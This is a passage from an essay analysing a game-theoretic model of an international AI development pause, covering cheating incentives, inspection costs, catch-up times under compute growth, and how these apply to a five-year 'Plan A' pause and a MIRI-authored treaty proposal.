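The available time shrinks even if both countries keep their word, because computing power still doubles every six months and a secret programme that starts later has more chips. A programme that starts when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

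Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. One that the other side catches in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance *q* of being caught in time satisfies

2.5 ≥ q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2,

which means that *q* must be at least 32%.

Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. In Gan's example, that pays for inspections that would take 18 months on average to discover a cheat, and 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of discovering one. From month 18.9, the other country can catch up in less than 6.9 months, so an agreement strict enough to deter cheating costs more than it is worth.

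| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

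Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 too little time remains for a cheating country to catch up before it ends. The calculation therefore stops applying at that point, but this doesn't mean the agreement breaks down. Even when cooperation holds, it offers limited security. On these payoffs, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating not worthwhile, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

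Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040 would last 60 months, more than three times as long as 18.9 months. If we extend Gan's equations to month 60, a country that started cheating then would catch up in just over a month, so inspections that were good enough in the first year would be almost useless by the fifth.

But the cheater in Gan's model uses its whole normal research programme, while Plan A is meant to leave a cheater with very few chips. Suppose it could hide 1.5% of its computing power. In Gan's model, research capacity rises with the square root of computing power, so the hidden programme would have about 12% of normal capacity. If its hidden chips had multiplied as fast as everybody else's, a cheater that began in month 60 would need nearly six months to catch up. If inspectors kept it from getting any new chips, it would need about 33 months, whenever it began.

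This rough calculation suggests that a five-year pause could work if inspectors found nearly all the existing chips and controlled the new ones. A pause that stopped companies from training stronger models but let them keep buying chips would be much more fragile. Gan's model pauses development at AIs that can automate software engineering, whereas Plan A pauses it at much stronger AIs, at the level of top experts. The stronger AIs would be better at alignment research, but perhaps also at helping a government cheat.

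Plan A's openness has a drawback here, because publishing all AI research would probably help the follower catch up sooner. Most of the follower's initial progress in Gan's example comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Halving the rate at which they spread lengthens the first catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If they spread twice as fast, the 33 months would fall to about 20. The countries could publish their safety research and keep some capability research secret, but inspectors and outside researchers would then find the rest harder to check.

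Gan stresses that the dates depend on invented payoffs. They also depend on each country being willing to restart the race when it catches the other cheating. If the race is as dangerous as in Gan's own takeoff scenario, with an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather be overtaken than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Greater fear of AI may therefore make a government less able to deter a rival from cheating.

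Another proposal doesn't rely on AIs to do the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development can proceed safely. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As Carlsmith understands them, the institute's leaders would use a global pause to enhance human researchers, for example by copying human minds into computers. Enhanced people would probably keep human motives, which avoids much of the circularity of using AIs to align AIs. But nobody knows how to copy a mind, and the pause might have to last far longer than the one in Plan A.
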